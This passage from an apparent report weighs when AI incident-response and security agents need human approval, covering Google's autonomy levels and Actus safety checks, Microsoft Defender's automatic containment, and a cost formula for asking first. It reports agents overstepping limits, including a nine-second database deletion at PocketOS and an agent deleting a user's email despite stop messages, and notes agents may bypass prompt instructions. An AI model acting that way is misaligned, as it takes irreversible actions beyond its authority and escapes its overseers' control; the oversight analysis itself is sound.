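For the shop's replica, the request could expire after ten minutes. The software would then stop sending traffic to replica 2, which is easy to reverse, and alert the next engineer on the list. Leaving a damaged copy in place until somebody answers only takes up disk space. The same rule would be much harder to defend for a request to disconnect an intruder.

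LegalZoom's incident agent investigates and can draft code changes for engineers to review, but it is read-only by default when it runs fully autonomously. The company left out the approval process because it couldn't count on a Slack request reaching someone during an outage when the agent needed an answer.

Even without that process, LegalZoom's incident agent posted conflicting conclusions and duplicate code changes for a single incident, because each restart began a new investigation without information from the previous one. LegalZoom now has the agent search for earlier work before it starts, and prevents investigations from overlapping. KedgeFlow's single-use permissions wouldn't prevent this duplication if each investigation obtained its own approval. Two requests to delete "the damaged replica" could then both be valid, and an engineer approving the second would need to know about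 the first.

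## Google's AI Operator: approval as a stage towards automatic repair

LegalZoom's incident agent doesn't have to wait for approval because it normally only reads. Google wants agents that can also repair systems without waiting, at least when the fault is routine. Its engineers see approval of each repair as a temporary stage, and think a well-tested agent should eventually do most of its work without it. They have built much of what this would require, and theirs is the strongest documented case for letting agents make repairs without approval.

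Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI coding tools to speed up software development up to fourfold, and Google wants to hold the cost of operations steady while that happens. But an agent that only recommends repairs still needs an engineer for each one. In *Agents in Action*, Peetz and Medrano Llamas say they would like to hand over routine capacity alerts, stuck releases and minor tickets first.

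In July 2025, Ramón Medrano Llamas said in the Google podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria* that every agent he had seen needed a person to verify its actions before it acted. He wanted to work next on the conditions for letting agents act alone. By May 2026, Google had reported that its AI Operator agent repaired minor incidents without approval.

### Five levels of autonomy

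Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels by the parts of the response that a person still performs.

| Level | What the software does | What a person does | What Google requires to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Raises alerts at most | Everything else | Nothing |
| L1, assisted | Investigates and suggests a cause | Chooses the repair and carries it out | Investigation tools that engineers actually use |
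| L2, partial | Proposes a repair and carries it out once approved | Approves each plan | Confidence that the agent reliably proposes correct actions, and a safe way to run them |
| L3, high | Chooses and carries out repairs in specific, well-defined situations | Often receives a notice, and handles unfamiliar incidents | High precision and strong safety controls, in proportion to the risk |
| L4, full | Plans several steps, watches the results and changes course until the system is stable | Has no required part in the incident | The ability to manage complex incidents from start to finish |

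Google describes two uses for L2, the approval gate. It is a fallback for when a safety check fails, and a "short-lived" state in which engineers learn to trust the safety checks. The fallback would remain even if every agent at Google reached L3, so a failed check would still require a person's approval.

The step from L2 to L3 removes the approver, so Google demands much more evidence for it. An agent advances only for particular kinds of incident, after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" in tests against incidents that people have checked. Google doesn't publish the success rate an agent must reach or the number of tests it must pass. A statistically significant result doesn't guarantee a high success rate, because an agent can have a success rate significantly above 80% and still be wrong one time in ten.

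Other designs are more specific about promotion. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026) describes agents that repair Microsoft's Azure network. To be promoted, an agent has to meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: success rate, time to resolution, unnecessary or incorrect actions, automatic rollbacks, and how often people overrule it. If it starts failing at one kind of incident, the software automatically reduces its authority over that kind. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes also requiring a recorded human authorisation for every promotion, but not for demotions. This is sensible because a mistaken promotion endangers the live system, while a mistaken demotion wastes some engineers' time.

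*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also accepts that agents can earn permission to act without approval, because nobody can approve every action in a long chain. But it ties the degree of oversight to the action's risk and reversibility. Google bases its levels on how well defined the situation is, and its definitions of them don't mention reversibility.

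### An alert's path through AI Operator

Suppose that one of Google's services starts returning errors in a single cell, a group of machines that engineers can take out of use together. AI Operator would handle the alert like this:

1. It runs several investigations in parallel. For these it can use findings from ordinary monitoring software, written instructions for particular repairs, and examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents.
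2. It settles on a likely cause and chooses a mitigation. In this case it decides to drain the cell, which means sending the cell's traffic elsewhere.
3. It can't drain the cell itself, so it asks a separate actuation service, Actus, which carries out changes from a catalogue of permitted repairs. Actus fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan.
4. Actus checks the plan. It does a dry run, confirms that the repair concerns an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict. Fixed rules also check that enough capacity is available and limit how many such changes can happen at once.
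5. If the checks pass and the incident is minor, Actus drains the cell without asking anyone. An engineer has to approve critical operations first.
6. Actus follows the drain until it succeeds or fails. AI Operator then waits for a set period. If the alert clears, its work is finished, and otherwise it investigates again and looks for another mitigation.

Engineers can watch the agent's reasoning and comment on any step. If the agent can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it calls an engineer and passes on its notes.

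GIRA and KedgeFlow also separate the model from the software that makes changes. But Google expects its checks to replace the approver in some cases, so they have to catch what an approver would have caught. They may do better than an approver when the action is a drain, because software can calculate from current data whether the other cells can take the extra traffic, which an engineer who has just woken up can't easily work out. The conflict check could also catch two approved removals that together break a service, which KedgeFlow can't do, provided that Actus has a record of both.

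The simple rule of requiring an open incident could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, where there was no incident. The rule would fail if an agent could declare an incident itself.

The checks can't account for facts missing from the data. A dry run of deleting the invented shop's "tmp" table would correctly show that no running program uses it, and the capacity and conflict checks would pass. Google's published examples of repairs in the catalogue are draining traffic and adding capacity. A catalogue without deletions protects the table better than any of the checks.

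### Sending a request back to a person

Actus also sets the level of autonomy for each request. If AI Operator requests a cell drain at L3 but the risk score is high or the live system is behaving oddly, Actus lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer. The same drain might therefore run unattended when traffic is low but need approval during a World Cup final, when the other cells are nearly full.

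This suits drains better than a fixed list of commands that need approval, and it produces fewer requests, which should reduce approval fatigue. But the engineers receive the difficult decisions without the easy ones that used to keep them in practice. They also receive them on busy evenings, when each minute of waiting affects the most customers. Google doesn't say how long a lowered request waits or what happens if nobody answers.

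Engineers can stop the agents at any time with Google's "Red Button" controls, which can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once. The controls act on Actus, which makes the changes, so they work whatever the model is doing, unlike Summer Yue's messages telling an agent to stop deleting her email.

A stop control is most useful for actions that take time or come in series. An engineer who sees cells draining one after another can halt the rest, but a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS will usually finish before anyone can stop it. Withdrawing L3 permission during a huge outage may also send engineers too many approval requests, so it might be better to temporarily block all new agent actions. In the blog post *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, Malesevic and Heiser (2026), two of Papapanagiotou's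 co-authors, require automated or manual backups for the AI systems and plans for keeping the business running if those systems fail.

### Scoring repairs against what engineers did

Google tests AI Operator by comparing its choices with the repairs that ended past incidents, but reliable records of those repairs have been hard to get. In the 2025 podcast, Swapnil Haria, a Google software engineer, said the company might have 1,000 incidents a day, and in 99% of them nobody had a good record of how the on-call engineer fixed the problem. His team asked colleagues to fill in spreadsheets, which they disliked. The logs from an incident might also disappear after 20 or 30 days, so the team couldn't keep testing agents on the same cases.

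His team used "escalate" to mean passing a problem to another service's engineers. Google's incident system used the word differently, and some people thought it meant raising the incident's severity, so the team switched to "delegate".

Google now collects the answers during the response. Software reconstructs what the engineers did from chat messages, notes and commands. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests which repair worked, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Google labels human-verified answers "Gold". It also uses "Silver" answers, which software generates and then calibrates against the Gold ones, and unverified "Bronze" answers.

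Google tests its agents on recent incidents every night and uses the results to decide whether a new version is fit for release. A language model grades the investigation, including the tools the agent used. Fixed rules grade the final repair, which counts as correct only if its parameters exactly match the verified answer. An answer of "roll back the release" scores nothing, because the agent has to name the right program and version.

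This strict rule would catch wrong targets like those at GitLab and Atlassian, which a looser test would mark as correct. Google reports precision (the share of the agent's repairs that match) and recall (the share of verified repairs that the agent finds). Precision matters more for an agent that acts alone, because the agent can pass incidents it isn't sure about to an engineer.

The people who verify answers also correct for errors in the automatic ones. In a hypothetical example, the automatic answers mark 950 of an agent's 1,000 repairs as correct. Experts check a sample and find that 4% of the repairs marked correct were wrong, while 20% of those marked wrong were right. The better estimate is 950 × 0.96 + 50 × 0.20 = 922 correct repairs, or 92.2% instead of 95%. The agent's estimated error rate rises from one in 20 repairs to about one in 13, which could decide whether it is ready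 for L3.

Because the scoring treats the engineer's choice as correct, the agent loses a point for choosing a different repair that would also have worked, and gains one for copying the engineer's mistake. An engineer who has just dealt with an outage may also accept the suggested answer without reading it, much as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, and a wrong answer would then enter the Gold data.

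More importantly for irreversible actions, the score doesn't weigh errors by the harm they cause. Restarting the wrong program counts the same as deleting the wrong database. Google would need to count destructive errors separately before the score could show that an agent can safely use a destructive tool unsupervised.

Past incidents also can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted. Haria pointed out that a programmer can test a coding agent's work in an isolated copy, but nobody would let a "rookie agent" drain a live cell to test its theory. L2 partly fills this gap by showing what the agent's own proposals do when a person approves them.

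### What Google has measured

Google reports that giving engineers a suggested cause, along with steps for verifying it, cut the average time from the start of an incident to its mitigation by 10%. It also reports that investigation dashboards, which collect the relevant evidence for each incident on one screen, cut that time by roughly 44% for the incidents they support.

The 10% figure comes from an A/B test that compared incidents with and without the suggestions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how they got the 44% figure. Product teams have built more than a hundred specialised checks for the dashboards, but they may have built them for the incidents that were easiest to diagnose, so other incidents might not see the same gain.

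Both figures measure software helping a person who then chose what to do, so neither measures unsupervised repair. If anything, the 44% weakens the case for removing the approver, because a company can save that much time while a person still decides. To show what L3 adds, Google would have to publish how long the remaining approvals take and compare outcomes with and without approval.

For AI Operator itself, Google reports only that it has "successfully run across thousands of incidents". Google doesn't say how many of those incidents involved L3 repairs, how often the repairs were correct, or how often they did harm. The white paper describes one incident in which the agent misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the problem. Another model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. This review is a good way to learn from errors, but it doesn't show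 how common they are.

Matt Zelesko, Google's head of reliability engineering, was more cautious in the month the white paper appeared. In Google's interview *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, he said of mitigation that "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point", and that Google allows agents to take only a few kinds of actions in production. He may have been describing the general rule, with AI Operator's minor incidents as an exception, or Google may have recorded the interview somewhat earlier. Either way, automatic repair by AI agents was probably still a small part of Google's work. Zelesko agrees with the white paper about the direction, however. He called the present caution "a period of time" and expects engineers to be on call much less in future.

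Some other systems also lack results. In their survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systems that use language models for operations. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two could make changes. Neither of those two had a controlled comparison from live use that measured both recovery and harm, which is the highest of the survey's five grades of evidence. The survey ranks deployment in production one grade lower, because it shows that people use a system but not that outcomes have improved.

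Zhao and colleagues also apply each grade only to the component tested. By that rule, Google's A/B test is good evidence for suggested causes but no evidence for automatic repair, although both belong to the same programme.

Two other large companies have published more relevant figures. Malik reports that the Azure network agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents by themselves, in minutes instead of hours. They made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, and customers noticed none of them. This is the most direct evidence here that unsupervised repair can work in a live system. But Malik doesn't say how many incidents the figures cover, or how often an agent chose the wrong repair when one was needed. The design also requires every action to be reversible, so the figures don't cover deletions.

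Meta's investigation agent agrees with senior on-call engineers about 80% of the time and has handled more than 1,000 incidents, according to @Scale's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026), the summary of a conference talk. The speakers describe supervised mitigation for low-risk, reversible actions as the next stage, and self-healing as the long-term outcome. Because the agent disagrees with the engineers about one time in five, it seems right to keep supervising even reversible repairs for now.

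### A controlled test of asking less often

Researchers can run a fuller comparison on a test system, where a bad repair harms nobody. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused faults in a simulated train-ticket service made of 41 programs. When a language model chose repairs with no check on risk, 21.4% failed or made things worse. With a fixed list of standard repairs, the rate was 18.3%. Their own software reduced it to 11.2%, partly by referring 36.5% of decisions to a person.

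Their formula counts failures as a share of all decisions, including those a person took over. If the reported rate does too, the software failed on about 18% (0.112 ÷ 0.635) of the decisions it made itself, which would be hardly better than the standard list. Most of the gain would then have come from recognising when not to act, which supports Google's fallback to L2 more than L3.

The software scores each repair separately for blast radius, reversibility and uncertainty, and rejects it if any score is over the limit. In one test, the payment service lost part of its network connection. The standard repair was a restart, which risked corrupting payments in progress. The restart scored 0.59 for irreversibility, over the limit of 0.55, so the software rejected it and drained the connections instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds. With a single combined score, the restart's good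 chance of success could have outweighed the danger to the payments. Google mentions a risk score in its account of Actus but doesn't say whether irreversibility has its own limit.

Dai and colleagues also made the software ask less often when engineers are busy. At a high workload it referred 2.8% of decisions to them, compared with 7.2% under a fixed threshold. This protects the engineers' attention, but they are busiest during the worst outages, when a wrong repair can do the most harm. Actus instead asks more often when the system is in an unusual state. Google's choice is better for irreversible actions, and an engineer who has no time to consider a deletion can refuse it.

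### The command-line example

In the simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, a person takes the final step. The agent receives a playbook for each repair, which can include how to check that the repair worked and how to undo it. Its tools have labels such as safe, reversible and destructive, and the system flags high-risk tools for stricter review.

A policy layer then checks whether the action is allowed in the current circumstances. One example rule forbids restarting a service everywhere during peak traffic, and another requires two people to approve. The program asks the engineer to confirm only after this check. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas write that this confirmation is important "at the moment" and will change as Google gains confidence in its agents and safety systems.

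The confirmation achieved very little in this example, because the restart that the engineer approved failed. An L3 agent would have tried the same restart, seen it fail and carried on investigating, perhaps a few seconds sooner. The agent in the example then traced the fault to an error in a recent settings change and wrote a correction, which the engineer still had to review and submit. That review is more valuable than approving the restart, because a faulty change could spread to every copy of the service.

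A company could also use the labels to add a rule that the five levels lack. It could let tools labelled safe or reversible move up to L3 as their record improves, but keep destructive ones at L2 however good the agent's record becomes. Google doesn't say that it does this, although its two-person rule shows that the same system can enforce such a policy.

### Decisions made in advance

Google's design handles many incidents without people, but it still relies on decisions people made beforehand. If the invented shop used a system like AI Operator, nobody would approve the rollback at 3:16. Weeks earlier, people would have decided that a rollback of the checkout page counts as a minor repair, put rollbacks in the catalogue, set the risk score above which the software must ask for approval, and verified the past incidents used for testing. They would be responsible for the result in much the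 same way as an approver.

Moving the decisions lets people make them in the daytime, with colleagues who know the database and the finance department's habits. They can also test a rule against hundreds of past incidents before using it, which nobody can do with a judgment made at three in the morning. The shop could learn about its tax records in time this way, if someone asks what each table is for before allowing an agent to delete any.

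An approver's mistake, however, usually harms one system, while a bad rule affects every incident that fits it until someone notices. The blank field in UniSuper's setup was in effect a decision made in advance, and a year later it led to a deletion that no one had intended. The people who write such rules therefore need reviewers, and a rule that permits a destructive action deserves at least as much scrutiny as a single request to take one.

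Evidence for promotion is also much easier to collect for some actions than for others. If an agent completes *n* independent repairs without doing harm, the highest harm rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Showing that an agent does harm less than once in 1,000 repairs therefore takes about 3,000 harmless repairs. Google may restart enough programs to collect that evidence quickly. The shop would need almost 30 years at two restarts a week, and 3,000 years for a deletion that comes up once a year.

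A company of Google's size can therefore treat approval as a temporary stage for restarts and drains, but rare deletions would always need approval. A smaller company could rely on its supplier's tests for common repairs, since restarting a program is much the same everywhere, but those tests can't show which of the company's own tables its finance department still needs.

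## Security containment: when waiting for approval does the damage

At two in the morning, an intruder signs in to the fictional shop's office network with a warehouse clerk's stolen password. From the clerk's computer, the intruder finds an administrator's password, uses it to reach the servers, copies the customer records and deletes the backups. The intruder then runs ransomware, a program that encrypts the shop's files, and offers to sell the shop the key needed to read them.

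The shop can't recall the copied records, and without a backup it can't read its own files unless it gets the key. Software could have stopped the attack at 2:03 by locking the clerk's account, which is a far milder action. If the alarm had been false, the clerk would have failed to sign in at eight and asked somebody to unlock the account.

Containment means cutting off a compromised machine or account so that an attack can't spread. The permanent loss comes from waiting, and the action is usually easy to reverse, so the usual argument for requiring approval instead supports acting first.

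### How fast intruders spread

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another on the same network. In criminal attacks it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). The average in its 2018 report was 1 hour and 58 minutes (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*). CrowdStrike has dropped its old target of detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within ten and remedying it within sixty, because the average intruder now reaches a second machine in about half an hour.

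Attacks run by AI agents can be faster still. In a campaign against at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. Columbus also reports that an agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. Coker (2026) reports in *Microsoft*, a news report on Microsoft's yearly security review, that AI has cut the time attackers need from days to minutes for finding passwords, spreading through a network and copying data out.

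Most of these figures come from companies that sell automatic defences, and the decoy was set up to be attacked. People still direct most of the attacks that Rapid7, another security company, tracks. An engineer who answers within twelve minutes would often be in time to stop an intruder moving at average speed, but at 2:03 she can't tell how fast this one is moving.

She also has less time than the breakout figures suggest, because breakout time is counted from when the intruder gets in, which is before the alarm. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers. The institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, which would have left ten minutes before an average breakout. It then took 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine to contain the attack, partly because its volunteers had to gather in person. Waiting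 for somebody to click Approve would have taken up a small part of those 28 hours. Software with permission to act could have saved many of those hours if it had recognised the attack.

### How Microsoft Defender acts without asking

Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. Microsoft describes three stages:

1. Defender combines signals from email, logins, devices and online applications into a single incident. A login from an unusual place could be an employee on holiday, but it looks much worse if the same account then starts trying to reach dozens of machines.
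2. It identifies the accounts and machines that the attacker controls.
3. If its confidence is high enough, it cuts them off while the attack is still going on.

The detectors use decision trees, neural networks and small language models built for the purpose. The software chooses from a short list of actions, all of which the company's security staff can undo. None of the detectors is a general agent that can run any command it writes.

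| Action | What it stops | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Disable user | Use of the account | Enable the account again |
| Contain user | The account's access to protected devices, while the account itself stays active | Choose Undo in the list of past actions |
| Contain device | Communication with a suspicious device | Choose Undo in the same list |
| Isolate device (in preview since May 2026) | Nearly all the device's network traffic, except to security services | Release it at any time, or let the isolation expire |

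Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* tells staff to release a contained account or device after they have dealt with the risk and finished investigating. Releasing it too early would let the intruder back in, so even a reversible action needs someone to judge when to reverse it.

A company's administrators can choose whether Defender's ordinary repairs on a group of devices run automatically. But Microsoft says that the semi-automatic setting still allows attack disruption to run without manual approval, which a company could easily overlook. To prevent attack disruption from acting on those devices without approval, the company has to exclude them.

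The best-documented case occurred at QNET, a direct-selling company, where an employee opened a malicious file. Two of Defender's detectors raised an alarm at 9:23:20. The software decided to isolate the computer at 9:25:02 and finished at 9:25:28, 128 seconds after the alarm. If an engineer had needed five minutes just to acknowledge a page, the isolation would have taken more than three times as long.

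Microsoft says this delay could have let the intruder steal passwords and gain lasting access. That is plausible, but nobody knows what the intruder would have done in five more minutes, and Microsoft chose the case to promote a new feature. In its timeline, the employee opened the file before 9:22, so the 128 seconds don't cover the whole intrusion. The case is good evidence that automatic isolation is fast, but weaker evidence of how much damage it prevented.

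### What Microsoft publishes about errors

Microsoft says, based on data from live systems, that its containment actions maintain a confidence level of at least 99%, meaning that at least 99% of detections are real attacks. At that rate, up to ten of every 1,000 actions Defender takes could be responses to harmless activity. Microsoft tests each new detector in audit mode, then introduces it gradually before general release.

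The overview omits how often each action was wrong, how long innocent employees stayed locked out and what the mistakes cost. Precision doesn't account for the attacks that Defender missed. It also doesn't measure whether the response to a real attack was proportionate, and the documented problems concern proportionality.

CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident in the spring of 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fraudulent website. Defender detected this and correctly responded by automatically disabling the account, forcing a new password and restricting logins on several devices. The security analysts didn't realise that Defender was responsible, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the company's security leaders, which wasted time.

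Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, built a laboratory network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working through several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the local administrator's, and nobody could get into that part of the network. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) treats this as a new kind of attack, in which an intruder deliberately triggers the defences to lock people out.

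Every detection in that test could have been correct, because the hostile activity was there. Measured by precision, the shutdown would therefore count as a success. The test also shows how a reversible action can become irreversible in practice, because undoing a lock requires a working account. It would be sensible to keep an emergency account that the software can't lock, although attackers would then want that account most.

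The test was small and artificial, and Microsoft declined to comment on it. The company told CSO Online that switching the feature off materially increases risk, and that customers should exclude particular users, devices or addresses where necessary. A limit on how many accounts the software may lock before a person reviews them would address the problem in Enriquez's test more directly. The software would still lock the first few accounts immediately, and would need approval once the response had become dangerous.

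### Why security staff disagree

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees work in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them. One analyst thought automated responses were too risky and doubted they were feasible. Another thought acting late was the greater risk, and said of an account locked by mistake that "the admin can unlock it the next day."

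Their jobs may explain part of the difference. The first analyst works for a company that protects other companies' systems, so a mistake interrupts a customer's business, while the second protects their own employer. They may also have had different actions in mind. Wrongly locking one account overnight is about the least harmful mistake in security, so even if software should be allowed to lock accounts without approval, it doesn't follow that it should be allowed to isolate a server.

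A manager in the same study described a mistake that could have done more harm. A language model kept marking the company's nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. If the model had been able to isolate machines, an engineer could have reconnected the backup server every morning, but the company would have had no new backups to restore from after a ransomware attack.

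Most of the people interviewed wanted somebody to check a model's output before it took effect. A majority also wanted models to lean towards false alarms, because a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary warning. That is reasonable when the alarm goes to a person, but if the same model can lock accounts without approval, every extra false alarm locks out an innocent employee. A company that moves from warnings to automatic containment therefore has to set the alarm threshold again. The interviews record opinions and can't show how often models miss attacks or raise false alarms.

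*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), a research design for the same job, sets different limits from Defender on what agents may do without human approval. Its agents may gather evidence freely, but a second model must check their reasoning before they take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox. Irreversible steps, which in this design include disconnecting a machine, need an analyst's approval. Defender takes the same action by itself when it isolates a workstation, and offers an undo button.

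The classification makes more sense if it counts the effects of disconnecting a machine as well as the lost connection. The connection can be restored, since somebody can plug the machine back in, and the design even requires the agent to write a script for reversing every action it proposes. But reconnecting a server doesn't restore whatever failed while the server was unreachable.

SENTINEL-RL's reported median cycle time of 6.3 seconds leaves out the time the analyst takes to respond to a recommendation. Vallabhaneni and colleagues say the figure covers the whole cycle, including approval, but their breakdown stops when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. About 60% of the 6.3 seconds is spent writing an explanation for the analyst. If the analyst took five minutes to respond, the cycle would take about 306 seconds.

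Approval also makes more sense for SENTINEL-RL because its verdicts are less reliable. On eight days of recorded network activity it hadn't seen, its precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of its alarms was false. None of the tests measured what its containment actions did to a working network.

Companies have even less evidence for letting other research systems act without approval. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. Microsoft's case for skipping approval rests on a short list of actions and a measured error rate, and a general agent with an administrator's password has neither.

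### A machine that can't go offline

Suppose Defender could isolate an intensive care monitor that alerts nurses when a patient's heart fails. Two minutes without a network could keep an alarm from reaching them. The hospital could reconnect the monitor with one click, but the patient might already have died. Similarly, if a computer that controls a factory furnace loses its connection at the wrong moment, the company may lose the batch or damage the furnace.

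Waiting is also dangerous there, because an intruder who encrypts the hospital's records may harm many patients. The campaign in Argentina shows that healthcare organisations are targets. So people who want to isolate immediately and people who want to ask first can both point to irreversible harm. They disagree because they have different machines in mind, and a single rule for the "isolate" command can't suit both machines.

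According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, an article about an earlier version, Microsoft excluded key systems from automatic disruption because wrongly isolating one could badly disrupt a business. Automatic isolation still covers only workstations. For critical machines, Defender uses narrower blocks that are meant to stop the attack while normal work continues.

A hospital could prepare narrower actions. It could let software immediately lock an office worker's account and block traffic from the offices to the ward, while leaving patient monitors connected to the nurses' station. Disconnecting a monitor would need approval from someone on the ward, because a security analyst can judge whether the monitor is compromised but not whether a patient is attached to it. Asking the ward takes longer, but staff there are the most likely to catch a mistake.

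### When asking is worth the wait

A company can compare the two risks with a short calculation. It needs seven quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong.
- *c* is the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong action.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead.
- *r* is the chance that the reviewer stops a right action.
- *W* is the cost of stopping a right action.
- *d* is the cost of delay per minute.
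- *t* is the wait in minutes.

If the software acts at once, the expected loss is *p·L*. If it asks first, some wrong actions still get past the reviewer, which costs *p*·(1 − *c*)·*L*. The reviewer may also refuse right actions, which costs (1 − *p*)·*r·W*, and the wait costs *d·t*. Asking is better when its total is smaller, which simplifies to:

*p·c·L* > (1 − *p*)·*r·W* + *d·t*

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

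In this example, which uses invented figures, the shop has already locked the clerk's account, and its agent now proposes erasing the order server because of suspected ransomware. The agent has a 2% chance of being wrong, in which case erasing the server would lose the shop $5 million in orders. The reviewer never rejects a correct action. Waiting twenty minutes for approval costs $20,000, or $1,000 a minute, because the intruder may still have some access.

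A perfect reviewer would prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000. Since waiting costs $20,000, review is worthwhile only if it catches more than 20% of wrong actions. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer with that catch rate would prevent an expected loss of $13,600, so the shop would do better not to ask for approval. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%, and a review with that catch rate would prevent $89,000. Since a classifier returns a decision in seconds, it would also avoid nearly all of the $20,000 cost of waiting.

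If nobody has locked the clerk's account yet, the chance of a mistake and the cost of waiting are the same as in the previous case, but a wrong lock costs only $500 in lost work.

| | Erase the order server | Lock the clerk's account |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the action is wrong | $5,000,000 | $500 |
| Loss prevented at a catch rate of 13.6% | $13,600 | $1.36 |
| Loss prevented at a catch rate of 89% | $89,000 | $8.90 |
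| Loss prevented by a perfect reviewer | $100,000 | $10 |
| Cost of waiting | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Catch rate needed | 20% | None is high enough |

Even a perfect reviewer would have to answer within 0.6 seconds to be worth waiting for. The analyst who would rather unlock an account the next day is right about this case.

Even a poor reviewer can be worth asking by the same calculation. If waiting costs nothing, the reviewer only has to catch an occasional mistake and never refuse a correct action. PocketOS was roughly in that position. But refusing correct actions quickly becomes expensive. If the shop's reviewer refused one correct erasure in a hundred, and each refusal cost $1 million, the cost of asking would rise by $9,800 and the break-even catch rate would rise to about 30%.

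The error rate matters just as much. If the other figures for the order server stay the same and the action is wrong about 9% of the time, as SENTINEL-RL's verdicts were, the reviewer needs to catch only 4.4% of the mistakes to justify the wait. At the 1% error rate that Microsoft's figure allows, the reviewer needs to catch 40%. Better detection therefore weakens the case for approval, although a detector's error rate is only a rough guide to how often the resulting action is wrong.

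### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that every minute of delay costs the same, but an intruder may do little damage for ten minutes and then reach the backups. If there were a 5% chance of that during the wait, with a loss of $2 million, waiting would cost an expected $100,000. Even the 89% reviewer would then not be worth asking about the order server. The formula also includes the cost of delay when there is no attack, but this error is small when *p* is small. Correcting it in the example lowers the cost from $20,000 to $19,600.

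It also treats each action separately. Eighteen wrong locks at $500 each come to $9,000, but locking all 18 accounts at once, as in Enriquez's test, costs far more because nobody is left to unlock them. An attacker who knows how the defences work can also deliberately make wrong actions more likely, so *p* measured last year may not hold during an attack.

An average is a poor guide for a company that couldn't survive the worst case. If losing its orders would bankrupt the shop, it may reasonably pay for a review that loses a little money on average, much as people buy insurance. The formula also ignores approval fatigue, which lowers *c*. The harm from waiting may fall on the hospital, and the harm from a wrong isolation on the patient. Adding the two in dollars hides a decision about whose risk counts for more.

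The formula covers only two choices, acting and asking first, but software can also act at once and then ask whether to continue. Microsoft's time-limited isolation makes this possible, but if nobody answers, the isolation expires and reconnects a machine that the intruder may still control. A hospital might accept that risk for a machine its patients depend on. The shop should keep the clerk's computer offline until somebody has checked it.

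## What governments ask for: Singapore, critical infrastructure agencies and the EU

Companies mostly decide for themselves which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. Governments have begun to advise them, but Singapore's framework and the security agencies' guidance are voluntary. The EU has passed human oversight rules into law, but they don't apply until December 2027 and probably won't cover most incident-response agents even then.

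### Singapore's four checkpoints

Singapore launched a framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
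- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the agent's job
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain price

IMDA gives examples of irreversible actions but no test for recognising one. Companies have to decide for themselves which actions are irreversible, and one of the framework's case studies shows how they can get this wrong. Dayos, a company that automates office software, scored each kind of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

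The 60% include requests for access, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. Only the person who made the request confirms the agent's action. But if the wrong person has already read something, withdrawing access doesn't undo the disclosure, so some of these actions are irreversible by Waghmare and Sufi's definitions. Dayos audits a sample only afterwards, which may reveal the mistake too late to prevent the disclosure.

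IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk, and approvers to know the field well enough to judge them. For high-risk actions, a company can also require the approver to write a reason before approving or rejecting. This could help with deletions, because an engineer who has to write "we have another copy" may check whether it's true, although a tired one could paste in the agent's explanation.

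IMDA also prefers enforcing approval in software to relying on an instruction in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". It gives this advice in a case study of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email.

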